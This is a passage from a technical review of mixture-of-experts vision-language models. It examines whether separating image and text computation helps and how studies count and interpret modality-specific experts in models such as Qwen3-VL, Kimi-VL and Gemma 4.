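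After switching to a better image encoder, Tong and colleagues compared separate FFNs with Mixture-of-Transformers, which also separates attention, and with a learned mixture of experts (MoE). The MoE had the lowest perplexity, 12.49, compared with 15.06 for separate FFNs. They argue that designers cannot know in advance how much capacity each modality needs, and that a router can learn it. But the MoE models in their design experiments had 13.5 billion parameters, almost six times as many as the model with separate FFNs. Text and image results also kept improving when Tong and colleagues increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 without changing the computation per token, so an unknown share of the MoE's advantage over separate FFNs comes from its size.

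They then asked whether some fixed separation still helps inside a routed model. Three versions each had 256 experts and used 16 per token:

| Always-active experts | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, private notes | Image-generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.802 | 27.392 | 0.360 |
| One for all tokens | 14.794 | 27.249 | 0.364 |
| One for text, one for images | 14.785 | 27.161 | 0.367 |

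The last version is best in every column, and Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that modalities benefit from dedicated computation. But from the first row to the last, perplexity falls by only 0.1% on web text and 0.8% on the notes, and the table has one run per version. At most, this result suggests that a small fixed split does no harm once a router is in place.

Tong and colleagues' experiments on training data may explain more about CogVLM than their architecture comparisons do. Adding video without captions to the training text slightly improved perplexity on web text, while adding images with captions hurt it most. They suspect that the captions' unusual style is more responsible than the images themselves. Wang and colleagues likewise attributed CogVLM's forgetting to the difference between caption data and ordinary text. If both groups are right, freezing Vicuna mainly kept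 it from picking up the style of captions, and the collapse in MMLU is poor evidence of a conflict between image and text computation. However, the models in these experiments already had separate FFNs, so video might have interfered more in a model with shared ones.

### Restricting the experts of a pretrained model

A fixed split has a different effect on a language model that already has experts. In *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to four such models and trained them on LLaVA's data under several routing rules. They compared each rule with ordinary routing, which ignores modality, on ten benchmarks with images and six with text only.

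Assigning each expert to one modality lowered scores by an average of 4.4% on the image benchmarks and 22.2% on the text benchmarks. MoIIE, a 2025 design, reserves some experts for images and some for text and shares the rest between them. In Bo and colleagues' version of MoIIE, the losses were 3.1% and 17.4%. Bo and colleagues, who reported all these figures, developed a competing method and chose the models to which they applied MoIIE. MoIIE's designers may have had better results with their own models.

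The large losses on text suggest that the fixed split failed because text lost experts it relied on. Every expert in these models had learned to process text before training on images began, so reserving 32 of 64 experts for images left text with only half of the experts it had used. In the model based on DeepSeekMoE, this cut the text scores by 26.2%, while reserving only 16 cut them by 14.5%. CogVLM avoids this damage because it adds a visual expert without taking anything away from text. The fixed split in Bo and colleagues' experiment therefore tests the effect of removing trained experts from text processing, rather than whether images benefit from having their own experts.

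Their own method, SMoES, encourages separation without enforcing it. It gives each token a text score and an image score that add up to one. At the input, a word has a text score of 1 and an image token a text score of 0. After each attention step, the text score $M$ becomes

$$M' = \frac{\lVert a \rVert\, \tilde{M} + \lVert h \rVert\, M}{\lVert a \rVert + \lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ is the output of attention, and $\tilde{M}$ is the average text score of the tokens it attended to, weighted by attention. Suppose a word directs 60% of its attention to image tokens and the rest to words, all with their original scores, and $h$ is three times as long as $a$. Its text score drops from 1 to $(0.4 + 3)/4 = 0.85$. A second version of SMoES instead estimates the score from how typical a vector is of image vectors and of text vectors in that layer.

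SMoES then sorts the experts by how much text they receive and divides them into eight groups. An extra training term rewards a high mutual information between a token's scores $m$ and the group $B_k$ that the router favours:

$$I(M;B) = \sum_m \sum_k P(m, B_k) \log \frac{P(m, B_k)}{P(m)\,P(B_k)}.$$

This quantity is zero if the choice of group is independent of modality, and it grows as the groups divide the modalities between them. Across the four models, SMoES improved scores by an average of 0.9% on image benchmarks and 4.2% on text benchmarks.

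Bo and colleagues also computed an index of separation, which is 0 if all experts receive image and text tokens in equal proportion and 1 if no expert receives both. For DeepSeekMoE, the results were as follows, with scores relative to ordinary routing:

| Routing | Separation index | Text benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups without the mutual-information term | 0.42 | +3.0% | +1.7% |
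| SMoES, scores from attention | 0.49 | +6.2% | +3.5% |
| SMoES, scores from typical vectors | 0.44 | +4.2% | +2.4% |
| SMoES with scores fixed at 0 or 1 | 0.90 | +0.5% | −0.3% |
| MoIIE, half of the experts open to both | 0.50 | −13.1% | −5.8% |
| Fixed split, 48 text and 16 image experts | 1 | −14.5% | −6.6% |
| Fixed split, 32 text and 32 image experts | 1 | −26.2% | −12.3% |

How cleanly a model's experts divide by modality does not predict how well the model performs. MoIIE and SMoES have almost the same separation index, but their overall results differ by more than nine percentage points. SMoES with fixed scores separates the modalities almost completely, yet it performs about as well as ordinary routing.

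Using the groups alone gives about half of SMoES's overall gain on DeepSeekMoE. The load-balancing term then spreads tokens evenly only within each group, so some of the improvement may come from looser balancing. The text averages also depend heavily on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths problems. They are means of relative changes, and the baseline solves only 10.5% of the GSM8K problems, so a one-point change in that score moves the average by about 1.6%.

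Separating experts by modality can save time even if accuracy stays the same. Large models spread their experts over several processors, and sending tokens between processors takes time. On one benchmark with two processors, SMoES reduced the share of image tokens that had to move between them from 97.7% to 15.0%.

### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Starting point | Generates images | Other difference | Better result |
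|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual expert or tuned language model (Wang and colleagues) | Dense text model | No | Visual expert doubles the parameters, and text weights stay frozen | Visual expert |
| 4 text + 4 image or 8 mixed experts (Lin and colleagues) | Scratch | Yes | Text can use 4 experts or 8 | Separate for images, mixed for most text |
| 2 fixed FFNs or 8 routed experts (Shukor and colleagues) | Scratch | No | Routed version has 4 times the FFN parameters | Routed |
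| Separate or shared FFNs (Tong and colleagues) | Scratch | Yes | 2.3 or 1.5 billion parameters | Separate |
| Separate FFNs or routed experts (Tong and colleagues) | Scratch | Yes | Routed version is larger | Routed |
| Fixed split or ordinary routing (Bo and colleagues) | MoE text model | No | Fixed split takes trained experts from text | Ordinary routing |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in starting point and number of parameters. In the three comparisons where both versions train from scratch and one has clearly more FFN parameters, the larger version performs better, whether its weights are separate or routed. When training starts from a pretrained language model, the version that leaves the text weights more intact performs better. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their conclusions, noting that Mixture-of-Transformers has worked well in models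 that start from a dense language model.

When a model generates images, its FFNs must learn to predict image tokens as well as words. Shared weights may face less conflict in a model that only writes text. MoMa's results fit this explanation, because its separate experts helped image prediction most. But Tong and colleagues' separate FFNs improved text too, and no study in the table tests the explanation directly by training the same architectures with and without image generation.

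A fixed split between modalities also becomes more limiting as the number of experts grows. With two FFNs, assigning one to each modality gives up little, because there are few other ways to route tokens. With 64 or 256 experts, a fixed split rules out many possible combinations, and the designers have to guess how many experts each modality needs. Lin and colleagues' mixed experts did better on most text with only eight experts, so a fixed split can be a disadvantage even with few experts.

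### What a lower loss cannot show

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure only how well the models predict their training targets. If a model with separate image and text FFNs beat one that assigned tokens to two equally large FFNs by an arbitrary rule, the result would show that dividing tokens by modality is useful, but not whether the image and text FFNs perform different operations or much the same operation on vectors in different regions of the residual stream.

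Equal losses also do not imply that two models work the same way. Rotating CogVLM's image vectors leaves its loss unchanged, and a model with shared weights that matched the loss of one with separate weights might still have divided its neurons between images and text.

Loss can also improve because of how a model trains, more than because of what the finished model is. When Lin and colleagues trained MoMa with a single FFN per modality for the first 10,000 steps, it needed 1.2 times less computation than a version that had four per modality from the start. Both versions end up with the same architecture, so the gain must come from how the weights and routers developed. Separate weights could help in the same way, by keeping image and text gradients apart early in training, even if the final weights were interchangeable.

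Testing that would require intervening in a trained model, for instance by sending image tokens through the text FFN and measuring how much worse the answers become. In CogVLM, worse answers after such a swap could reflect a real difference in function, an arbitrary difference in the directions the two FFNs use, or both. A modality-agnostic model is easier to test because its experts all read from the same stream, and a researcher can begin by counting how many image tokens go to each expert.

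## Counts of which experts image and text tokens use

Researchers make a routing map by running a trained model on images and text and recording which experts the router picks for every token in every layer. Ge and colleagues did this for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B with 600 image-question pairs, labelling each token as image, text or one of the markers around an image. An expert's image load, $p_I$, is the fraction of image-token selections in its layer that go to it, and its text load, $p_T$, is the same fraction for text tokens. If routing were perfectly even, both loads would equal one divided by the number of experts in the layer, which is 0.78% in Qwen3-VL.

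A map of Qwen3-VL therefore holds 6,144 pairs of loads, one for each expert. To call some of these experts "image experts", a researcher also has to turn each pair into a single number and choose a cut-off. Depending on these choices and on the text in the sample, the number of image experts can range from 462 to about 3,700.

### Measures of preference

For Aria, Li and colleagues divided each expert's image load by its text load. Tong and colleagues used a score that runs from −1, for an expert that only image tokens use, to +1, for one that only text tokens use. Ge and colleagues used what they call the balanced text share. In the same notation, the ratio $r$, the score $S$ and the balanced share $b$ are

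$$r = \frac{p_I}{p_T}, \qquad S = \frac{p_T - p_I}{p_T + p_I}, \qquad b = \frac{p_T}{p_I + p_T}.$$

These are one measure on three scales, since $b = 1/(1+r)$ and $S = 2b - 1$. The studies differ in where they draw the line:

| Rule | Image-to-text ratio | Balanced text share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vision expert" (Tong and colleagues) | Above 3 | Below 25% | Below −0.5 |
| Ten-to-one rule (Ge and colleagues) | Above 10 | Below 9.1% | Below −0.82 |
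| 5% rule (Ge and colleagues) | At least 19 | At most 5% | At most −0.9 |
| Upper limit of the colour scale in Aria's plot (Li and colleagues) | 50 | 2% | −0.96 |

Ge and colleagues define an expert as vision-exclusive if it meets the ten-to-one rule and its image load is above the even share. The second condition is needed because the ratio doesn't show how busy an expert is. An expert with 2% of a layer's image selections and 0.04% of its text selections has a ratio of 50, and so does an expert with 0.05% and 0.001%. In a layer with 128 experts, the first processes image tokens at about two and a half times the even rate, while the second hardly runs.

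### The base-rate problem

A simpler measure is the raw text share: of all the tokens that used an expert, the fraction that were text. This depends on the mix of tokens in the sample as well as on the expert. With $n$ image tokens for every text token, it equals

$$\frac{p_T}{p_T + n\,p_I}.$$

In Ge and colleagues' prompts, Qwen3-VL receives about 18 image tokens per text token, so an expert that both types use at the same rate has a raw text share of 1/19, or about 5%. It looks like an image expert even though its balanced share is 50%.

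Suppose a layer receives 18,000 image tokens and 1,000 text tokens, and each token uses eight of 128 experts. That makes 144,000 image selections and 8,000 text selections. Four invented experts show how the measures behave:

| Expert | Image selections | Text selections | Raw text share | Balanced text share | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,440 (1%) | 80 (1%) | 5.3% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
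| B | 1,440 (1%) | 20 (0.25%) | 1.4% | 20% | 4 | −0.6 |
| C | 2,880 (2%) | 8 (0.1%) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 20 | −0.9 |
| D | 288 (0.2%) | 0 | 0% | 0% | Infinite | −1 |

Expert A has no preference for image or text tokens. Expert B is a vision expert by Tong and colleagues' rule but fails both of Ge and colleagues' rules. Expert C passes all three. Expert D has the most extreme score in the table but fails the ten-to-one rule because image tokens, like text tokens, seldom use it.

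In Ge and colleagues' data, 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts have a raw text share below 5%. This means little, because with $n = 18$ the formula gives a share below 5% for any expert whose text load is less than about 95% of its image load.

Ge and colleagues trace the raw share to Marsili and colleagues, whose published counts do not have this problem. Marsili and colleagues sampled 3,840 image tokens and 3,840 text tokens, so $n = 1$ and the raw and balanced shares are identical. The distortion appears only when someone applies the same formula to ordinary prompts.

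An expert's total load can also mislead when image tokens far outnumber text tokens, because it mostly reflects where the image tokens go. *MoTE* (2025) describes a model in which each layer has a shared expert and four routed experts, and each token uses one of the four. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the four routed experts receive similar numbers of tokens overall, although image and text tokens are distributed among them in different proportions. Each image takes up 729 tokens, so if a question has 81 tokens, text makes up only a tenth of the total. Even if image tokens were spread evenly and every text token went to the same expert, that expert's share of all tokens would be 32.5% instead of 25%.

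### Three counts for Qwen3-VL

| Model | Routed experts | Rule | Image side | Text side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 5% rule, equal samples (Marsili and colleagues) | 462 | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 5% rule (Ge and colleagues) | 983 | 89 |
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | Ten-to-one rule | 727 | 213 |
| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | 5% rule | 208 | 9 |
| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | Ten-to-one rule | 144 | – |
| Gemma 4 | 3,840 | 5% rule | 292 | 521 |
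| Gemma 4 | 3,840 | Ten-to-one rule | 123 | – |

Ge and colleagues find 983 image-leaning experts and 89 text-leaning ones in Qwen3-VL under the 5% rule, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Under the ten-to-one rule, they find 727 and 213, or 3.4 to 1. Image-leaning experts are more common under both rules, but the size of the imbalance depends heavily on which rule is used.

The ten-to-one rule counts fewer image experts than the 5% rule, despite its looser ratio, because it also requires an expert to receive more than an even share of image tokens. A ratio of 19 is also above 10, so an expert that passes the 5% rule can fail the ten-to-one rule only on load. At least 256 of the 983 image-leaning experts (983 minus 727) must therefore receive no more than an even share of image tokens. Text tokens rarely use these experts, and image tokens don't use them much either, as with expert D. In Gemma 4,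 the same subtraction gives at least 169 of 292.

Marsili and colleagues' 462 is harder to reconcile with the 983, because both counts use a 5% cut-off and give the two token types equal weight. The most likely cause is the choice of inputs. Ge and colleagues' text tokens come from prompts that also contain an image. Marsili and colleagues took their text tokens from text-only datasets in medicine, law, science and mathematics, and their images include tissue slides, flowers and charts.

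Measurements by Ge and colleagues show that whether experts count as "vision-exclusive" depends on the text used for comparison. In Qwen3-VL, image tokens put 24.8% of their selections on the 727 vision-exclusive experts. The share is 0.6% for the text in the image prompts, 1% to 4% for ordinary text, and 2.7% for a sample of chat instructions. Replacing the text of the image prompts with chat instructions would thus lower the group's overall ratio of image share to text share from about 41 to 1 to about 9 to 1, and the group as a whole would no longer meet the ten-to-one rule that defined it.

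Marsili and colleagues also found that the distribution of text shares has two peaks, one at 0–5% and another at 60–65%, where they counted 433 experts. Hartigan's dip test, which checks for more than one peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The first peak can produce part of the second by arithmetic alone, which weakens the evidence for two kinds of expert. The text loads in a layer add up to one, so if text tokens select image experts less often, they must select the other experts more often. Suppose image tokens use all experts evenly, while text tokens never use a quarter of them and use the rest evenly. Each of the remaining experts then has a text load of 4/3 of the even share and a text share of 4/7, or 57%. The distribution would have peaks at 0% and 57% even if the second group were not specialized for text.

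The preferences do not seem to depend on image size. When Marsili and colleagues repeated the count with images of different widths, most experts stayed on the same side of the 50% line. This test is lenient, because an expert could move from 2% to 45% without crossing that line.

### Kimi-VL and Gemma 4

Ge and colleagues describe Kimi-VL's distribution as having the same shape as Qwen3-VL's, with 208 image-leaning and 9 text-leaning experts. Marsili and colleagues describe most of Kimi-VL's experts as neutral. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because 208 is only an eighth of the model's experts and the rest could well be close to neutral. But 208 experts in the lowest twentieth of the scale should show up as a peak, since an even spread would put about 83 there. Different text samples could also explain this discrepancy.

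Marsili and colleagues suggest that Kimi-VL has fewer specialised experts because it has 64 per layer, compared with 128 in the other two models. That explanation is doubtful because Aria also has 64 routed experts per layer, and Li and colleagues found strongly visual experts in most of its layers.

Gemma 4 has the opposite imbalance, with 292 image-leaning and 521 text-leaning experts. The main reason may be that it concentrates image tokens on a few experts. In each layer, the 16 experts that image tokens use most take 73% of all image selections, compared with 34% in Qwen3-VL. The other 112 experts share the remaining 27%, an average of 0.24% each. If an expert with that average image share also takes an even share of text selections, 0.78%, its text-to-image ratio is 3.2 to 1. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL gives 1.3 to 1. Concentrating image tokens on a few experts therefore shifts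 most of a layer's experts towards text, even if text routing doesn't change.

Ge and colleagues summarise this spread as an effective number of experts, the exponential of the entropy of the image loads. This is the number of equally used experts that would have the same entropy. It is 96 of 128 for Qwen3-VL, 55 of 64 for Kimi-VL and 35 of 128 for Gemma 4.

The experts that image tokens use most are often dual-use, meaning they also process text, especially in Gemma 4. The top 16 experts in each of that model's layers total 480. Of these, 84 are vision-exclusive and receive 13% of image selections, while the other 396 are dual-use and receive 60%. Qwen3-VL's 768 top experts divide more evenly, with 344 vision-exclusive experts receiving 16.5% of image selections and 424 dual-use experts receiving 17.7%. Across all of Qwen3-VL's experts, about three quarters of image selections go to experts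 outside the vision-exclusive set, so studying only that set would miss most of the routed computation at image positions.

### Models that also generate images

Tong and colleagues also found more text experts than vision experts, in a model they trained from scratch with 256 experts per layer. They measured its routing on web text and captioned photographs that it had not seen in training. Because load balancing encourages the model to use all experts equally, they take the larger number of text experts as a sign that language needs more parameters than vision.

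The counts alone don't establish that reading. With a three-to-one rule, narrow image routing alone could produce a surplus of text experts, as the calculation for Gemma 4 shows. Tong and colleagues' model also differs from Qwen3-VL in several ways that could affect routing: it was trained on text and images together from the start, half its training data was text, and it predicts image tokens as well as taking them as input.

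In *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*, Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) added image generation to LLaMA-MoE, a finished language model. LLaMA-MoE's developers had split each FFN of the dense model LLaMA-2-7B into 16 experts, four of which process each token. Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues expected image tokens to go to experts that text seldom used. After training the routers and experts on 7.5 million captioned images, they reported that separate pathways for images and text had emerged.

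The routing in this model is modality-agnostic only in the sense that the router receives no label for token type. Dutt and colleagues also added LoRA adapters to the attention weights for image tokens alone, so the vectors the router receives have already passed through type-specific weights, which may account for some of the separation. The model's average score on nine text benchmarks barely changed, from 60.47 to 60.33, which is consistent with image training mostly changing experts that text seldom uses. But restricting the adapters to image tokens also protects text performance. When Dutt and colleagues applied adapters to all tokens, the average fell to 45.12.

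### Where in the model the separation occurs

In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied separation by depth in an embedding model, which turns an input into a single vector for search. They adapted it from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a vision-language model with 40 layers and 256 routed experts per layer. They recorded how often the model used each expert for ten categories of input and compared the distributions. These differed about three times as much between input types, such as photographs and plain text, as between tasks with the same type of input. Photographs and videos used largely the same experts, while document pages and plain text each used a more distinct set.

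Unlike most counts, this comparison includes a useful baseline for how much routing varies within one type of input. But it compares whole inputs, and a photograph may come with a written instruction, so the input types don't fully separate image tokens from text tokens.

| Model | Measure | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Aria | Ratio, for photographs, video and PDF pages | One expert strongly visual in all three domains in each of layers 4, 5, 14–17 and 20 |
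| Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, Gemma 4 | Divergence between image and text routing | 0.2 to 0.5 bits in every layer |
| Model trained by Tong and colleagues | Experts beyond three to one | Mostly text experts early, more vision and multimodal experts later |
| Model adapted by Cui and colleagues | Distance between input types | Large early, then fading, with a brief return in the last layer |
| MoTE | Image tokens per expert | Expert 1 often processes image tokens in the first layer and the last five |

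The studies by Tong and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues agree most closely, as both found that image and text routing overlap more in later layers. Tong and colleagues call this a strategy of separating first and integrating later. The overlap suggests that image and text vectors become more alike to the router, but it doesn't show that the later experts combine information from the two, which only attention can do.

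This pattern does not hold in every model. Aria's consistently visual experts include several in the middle of its 28 layers. In the three models that Ge and colleagues mapped, image and text routing differ at every depth, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.2 to 0.5 bits. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and one bit for distributions with no expert in common, so no layer separates the two types of token completely. Cui and colleagues report a Jensen-Shannon distance, which is normally the square root of the divergence, so 0.2 to 0.5 bits would be 0.45 to 0.71 on that scale. Comparing the two studies' plots requires converting one of them first.

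Some of the differences in the last layers probably have nothing to do with vision. In a model that only writes text, the output of the last layer's experts at image positions cannot affect the answer, as with CogVLM's last image FFN. An image preference in MoTE's last layer therefore cannot reflect anything the answer depends on. This does not apply to the four layers before it.

The same argument limits what Cui and colleagues can conclude from the brief return of separation in their model's last layer, which they connect with forming the output vector. The model takes that vector from one special token, so which experts the last layer uses at image positions has no effect on the result. Cui and colleagues also describe the overall separation as emerging while they adapted the model for search. In their best-scoring version, however, the router stayed frozen, so much of the separation may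 come from Qwen3.5 itself. Mapping expert use in Qwen3.5 before the adaptation would settle this.

Expert numbers also don't correspond across layers. MoTE's expert 1 in the first layer and expert 1 in the last are different networks, so an image preference in both is not evidence of a single visual module running through the model.

### Preference without specialised computation

A routing map counts every selection equally, even though a layer gives its chosen experts different weights. Marsili and colleagues found that the top-ranked expert receives the largest weight on average, though never more than 0.5, and that the weights fall more steeply with rank for text tokens than for image tokens. Two experts with the same image load can therefore contribute very different amounts if one usually ranks first among the experts chosen for an image token and the other ranks last. Adding up the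 routing weights instead of counting selections would correct for this.

Even a weighted map leaves out Kimi-VL's shared experts and Gemma 4's dense FFN, which process both image and text tokens. Heavy use also doesn't show that an expert is necessary. When Ge and colleagues removed all 727 vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

A map of expert use can separate image tokens from text tokens even when all the experts are identical. MoTE starts the four routed experts in each layer from the same pretrained FFN, so they compute the same function before training begins. Yet a router with random weights would probably already send image and text tokens to them in different proportions, because the two types of vector lie in different regions of the residual stream. Such a router would give about half the experts higher average scores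 on image tokens and the other half higher average scores on text tokens.

A text share of 50% for every expert is therefore the wrong baseline for judging whether a router has learned to separate images from text. A better baseline would come from routing the trained model's vectors in each layer with random router rows of the same lengths as the learned ones, then counting again. Only separation beyond that baseline would be evidence that training taught the router to treat images and text differently, and even then the experts could be interchangeable.

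## What image and text experts respond to

A routing map shows which experts process image tokens, but not which property of the tokens leads to that routing. An expert that receives most patches of X-ray images might respond to their medical content or to their grey tones and soft edges. It might also receive them only because their vectors lie close together, for whatever reason.

### Domains and object classes

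Marsili and colleagues looked for such properties in the vectors that determine routing. They sampled patches from 12 image datasets, including tissue slides, flowers, charts and geometry problems, and found each patch's nearest neighbours among the vectors. They then measured how often neighbours share a label. If $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ vectors nearest to vector $i$, and $y_i$ is its label, this purity is

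$$P_k = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_k(i)} [\,y_j = y_i\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Each kind of label had 12 equally common values, so a label unrelated to the vectors would score about 8%.

In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, image vectors had the highest purity when labelled by dataset, and much lower purity when labelled by the patch's average colour or its position in the picture. Text vectors had higher purity for part of speech than for dataset. Another comparison used three domains as labels, with two datasets for each: medicine, mathematics and remote sensing (satellite and aerial images). Domain gave the highest purity for images, while part of speech was only narrowly ahead for text.

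Marsili and colleagues conclude that low-level properties don't explain the visual clusters, but they tested only colour and position. Images from the same dataset can also look alike in other ways. Satellite and aerial images share a viewpoint from above, and tissue slides share textures that hardly occur in charts. The purity measure is also biased towards the dataset label, because it excludes only the patch itself from its neighbours. Other patches of the same picture still count, and their vectors are probably close because the encoder has already mixed information between them. If half of every patch's neighbours came from its own picture, purity by dataset would be at least 50%, regardless of the other half. Excluding neighbours from the same picture would fix this.

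A test on object classes comes closer to meaning, and it concerns the experts themselves. Marsili and colleagues took 100 images from each of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small labelled photographs. An expert was active for an image if it received at least $m$ patches, with $m$ between 3 and 16, and it joined the class's set $S_c$ if it was active for at least 60% of the images. For each of the 19,900 pairs of classes, they computed the overlap

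$$J(a,b) = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}$$

and subtracted the average overlap of the two classes with all the others. The result fell as the classes grew further apart in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories ($r = -0.38$ in Qwen3-VL, and about $-0.35$ in Kimi-VL and $-0.34$ in Gemma 4).

A correlation of $-0.38$ means that semantic distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap. Some of that 14% may be due to visual similarity, since related things tend to look alike. To address this, Marsili and colleagues point to pairs such as jellyfish and sea slugs, or tabby cats and golden retrievers, which share many experts despite looking different. But these examples are hand-picked, and tabbies and retrievers both have fur and often appear in similar settings. It would be more convincing to measure the visual similarity of all 19,900 pairs and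 check how much of the correlation remains after controlling for it.

### Reading a preference from the router's weights

ExpertLens, the method that Marsili and colleagues built on these findings, assigns experts to domains without running the model on examples from them. An expert prefers vectors that point the same way as its router row $w_e$. If the output layer's row for "tumour" also points roughly that way, the expert probably attracts medical content. ExpertLens therefore applies the logit lens to the router row, as if the row were a vector in the residual stream:

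$$z_e = W_U w_e, \qquad S_e(d) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_e} \mathrm{Rel}(v, d).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_e$ contains the ten vocabulary items with the highest scores in $z_e$, and $\mathrm{Rel}(v,d)$ is 1 if Qwen3-VL, used as the judge, assigns item $v$ to domain $d$. An expert counts as a specialist if $S_e(d)$ is at least 0.9, so at least nine of its ten items must fit the domain.

In Qwen3-VL, this rule labels 1,103 experts as medical, 1,290 as remote sensing and 2,768 as mathematical. The mathematical experts make up 45% of all experts in the model, a large share for one speciality. Marsili and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's labels are noisy. In their examples, the judge labels the suffixes "ly" and "ness" as medicine, a line break as remote sensing, and single digits as mathematics, although digits also occur in dates and prices.

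The experts' labels predict routing. In layer 18, both image and text tokens from medical and remote-sensing datasets went most often to the experts with the matching label. For mathematics, the match was weaker for text tokens.

Marsili and colleagues then used the labels to decide which experts to train. They adapted Qwen3-VL by reinforcement learning to mathematics, medicine and remote sensing in turn, updating the selected experts along with the routers, the query, key and value matrices and the output layer. This changed 21.7% to 47.0% of the parameters and ran 4.0 times as fast as full fine-tuning on average. (In Kimi-VL the speed-up was only 1.53-fold.)

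| Weights updated in Qwen3-VL | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| ExpertLens experts and shared parts | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Random experts and shared parts | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |

The key comparison, with random experts, gives mixed support to the labels. ExpertLens did better than a random selection of the same size, most clearly in mathematics. But when Marsili and colleagues drew the random experts only from those that ExpertLens had rejected, the mathematics score matched ExpertLens's. This selection had no "mathematical" experts, yet it beat the fully random one, in which nearly half the experts had that label. That is hard to explain if the label identifies the experts that matter. Performance also depends heavily on the shared parts. In a separate comparison, training the selected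 experts alone gave 52.2% in mathematics, and adding the routers raised this to 63.4%.

### Changing the format but not the content

If experts respond to what an image depicts, they should also respond to the same content in another format. Ge and colleagues tested this with ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters, for 300 concepts. They gave the models each picture as text, so it depicted a shape without producing any image tokens.

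For ASCII art, the vision-exclusive experts received 0.8 to 1.2 times the share of selections they would get under uniform routing. Their share was much lower for captions of the same concepts, and only 0.05 to 0.2 times the uniform share for the text in ordinary image prompts. But when Ge and colleagues destroyed the picture by shuffling the characters within each line, the routing barely changed. It diverged by 0.011 to 0.014 bits between intact and shuffled art, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 bits between ASCII art and other kinds of text. They conclude that the experts respond to runs of non-linguistic characters rather than to the shapes.

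This shows that token statistics alone can bring text to experts that normally process images. The result is weaker evidence that the experts don't respond to meaning, because Qwen3-VL could hardly recognise the pictures even before they were shuffled. It recognised 31.7% of the intact ones in a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%. If the model extracts almost no shape from the characters, shuffling them should change little, whether the experts respond to token statistics or to meaning. Rendering the same art as an image raised recognition to 60.7%, so shuffling the rendered versions would be a fairer control.

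Within real images, vision-exclusive experts respond only slightly more to the important parts than to the background. Ge and colleagues traced image tokens back to their patches in V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large scenes. In Qwen3-VL, patches inside the box around the target object used these experts at 2.7 times the uniform rate, and background patches used them at 2.3 times. The load also rose with the amount of detail in a patch, as it did for dual-use experts, so detail could explain the small gap between target and background. Relevance to the question can't explain the gap if the image comes first, because the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to later text.

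Xu, Hong and colleagues held content fixed more successfully by rendering written text as images, which Qwen3-VL reads well. They classed an expert as visual if the model selected it more often for image versions of general chat instructions than for the text versions, by a margin of 0.2 in selection frequency. Both versions cover the same topic, so these experts must respond to the format or to something that comes with it. They are mainly in the early and final layers. Experts selected more often for mathematical text than for general text are mainly in the middle layers, and the two groups hardly overlap.

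Xu, Hong and colleagues also rendered 500 mathematics problems in three styles of increasing visual complexity and compared the routing for each style with that of the plain text. The divergence from text was nearly the same for all three styles in the early and final layers, but it varied by style in the middle layers, where routing was otherwise most alike for image and text. So appearance can change routing even when the problem stays the same, and it does so in the layers where preferences for a subject are strongest. Part of this effect may be indirect, if a busier image changes how well the model reads the problem.

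Tong and colleagues found that their image-generating model used vision experts at similar rates throughout the steps from noise to finished picture. It also relied on a similar set of experts for understanding and generating images. These experts seem to be general-purpose within vision, at least across tasks.

### The dispute over experts in language models

Researchers who study text-only models disagree about whether experts specialize by subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted MMLU questions into nine domains and looked for experts that rank highly in almost all of them. In three models, they found a "standing committee" of one to five experts per layer, which received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. One of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers of 128 experts, as does Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The committee's experts repeatedly processed words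 such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to varying experts outside the committee.

The size of the committee's share may depend partly on the method, because Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end alike. On ordinary web text in ten languages, the committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were still small, but their share ranged from 12% to 66% depending on the layer. Specialists can also exist alongside a common core of experts. The focus on function words is consistent with the finding that text vectors cluster by part of speech.

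Other studies describe experts in finer detail than by domain. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that one expert responds to many unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection, then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average. The average would be 1 if each expert had a single speciality, and about 16.6 under random assignment. One expert responded to both "spices and herbs" and instructions in the programming language C.

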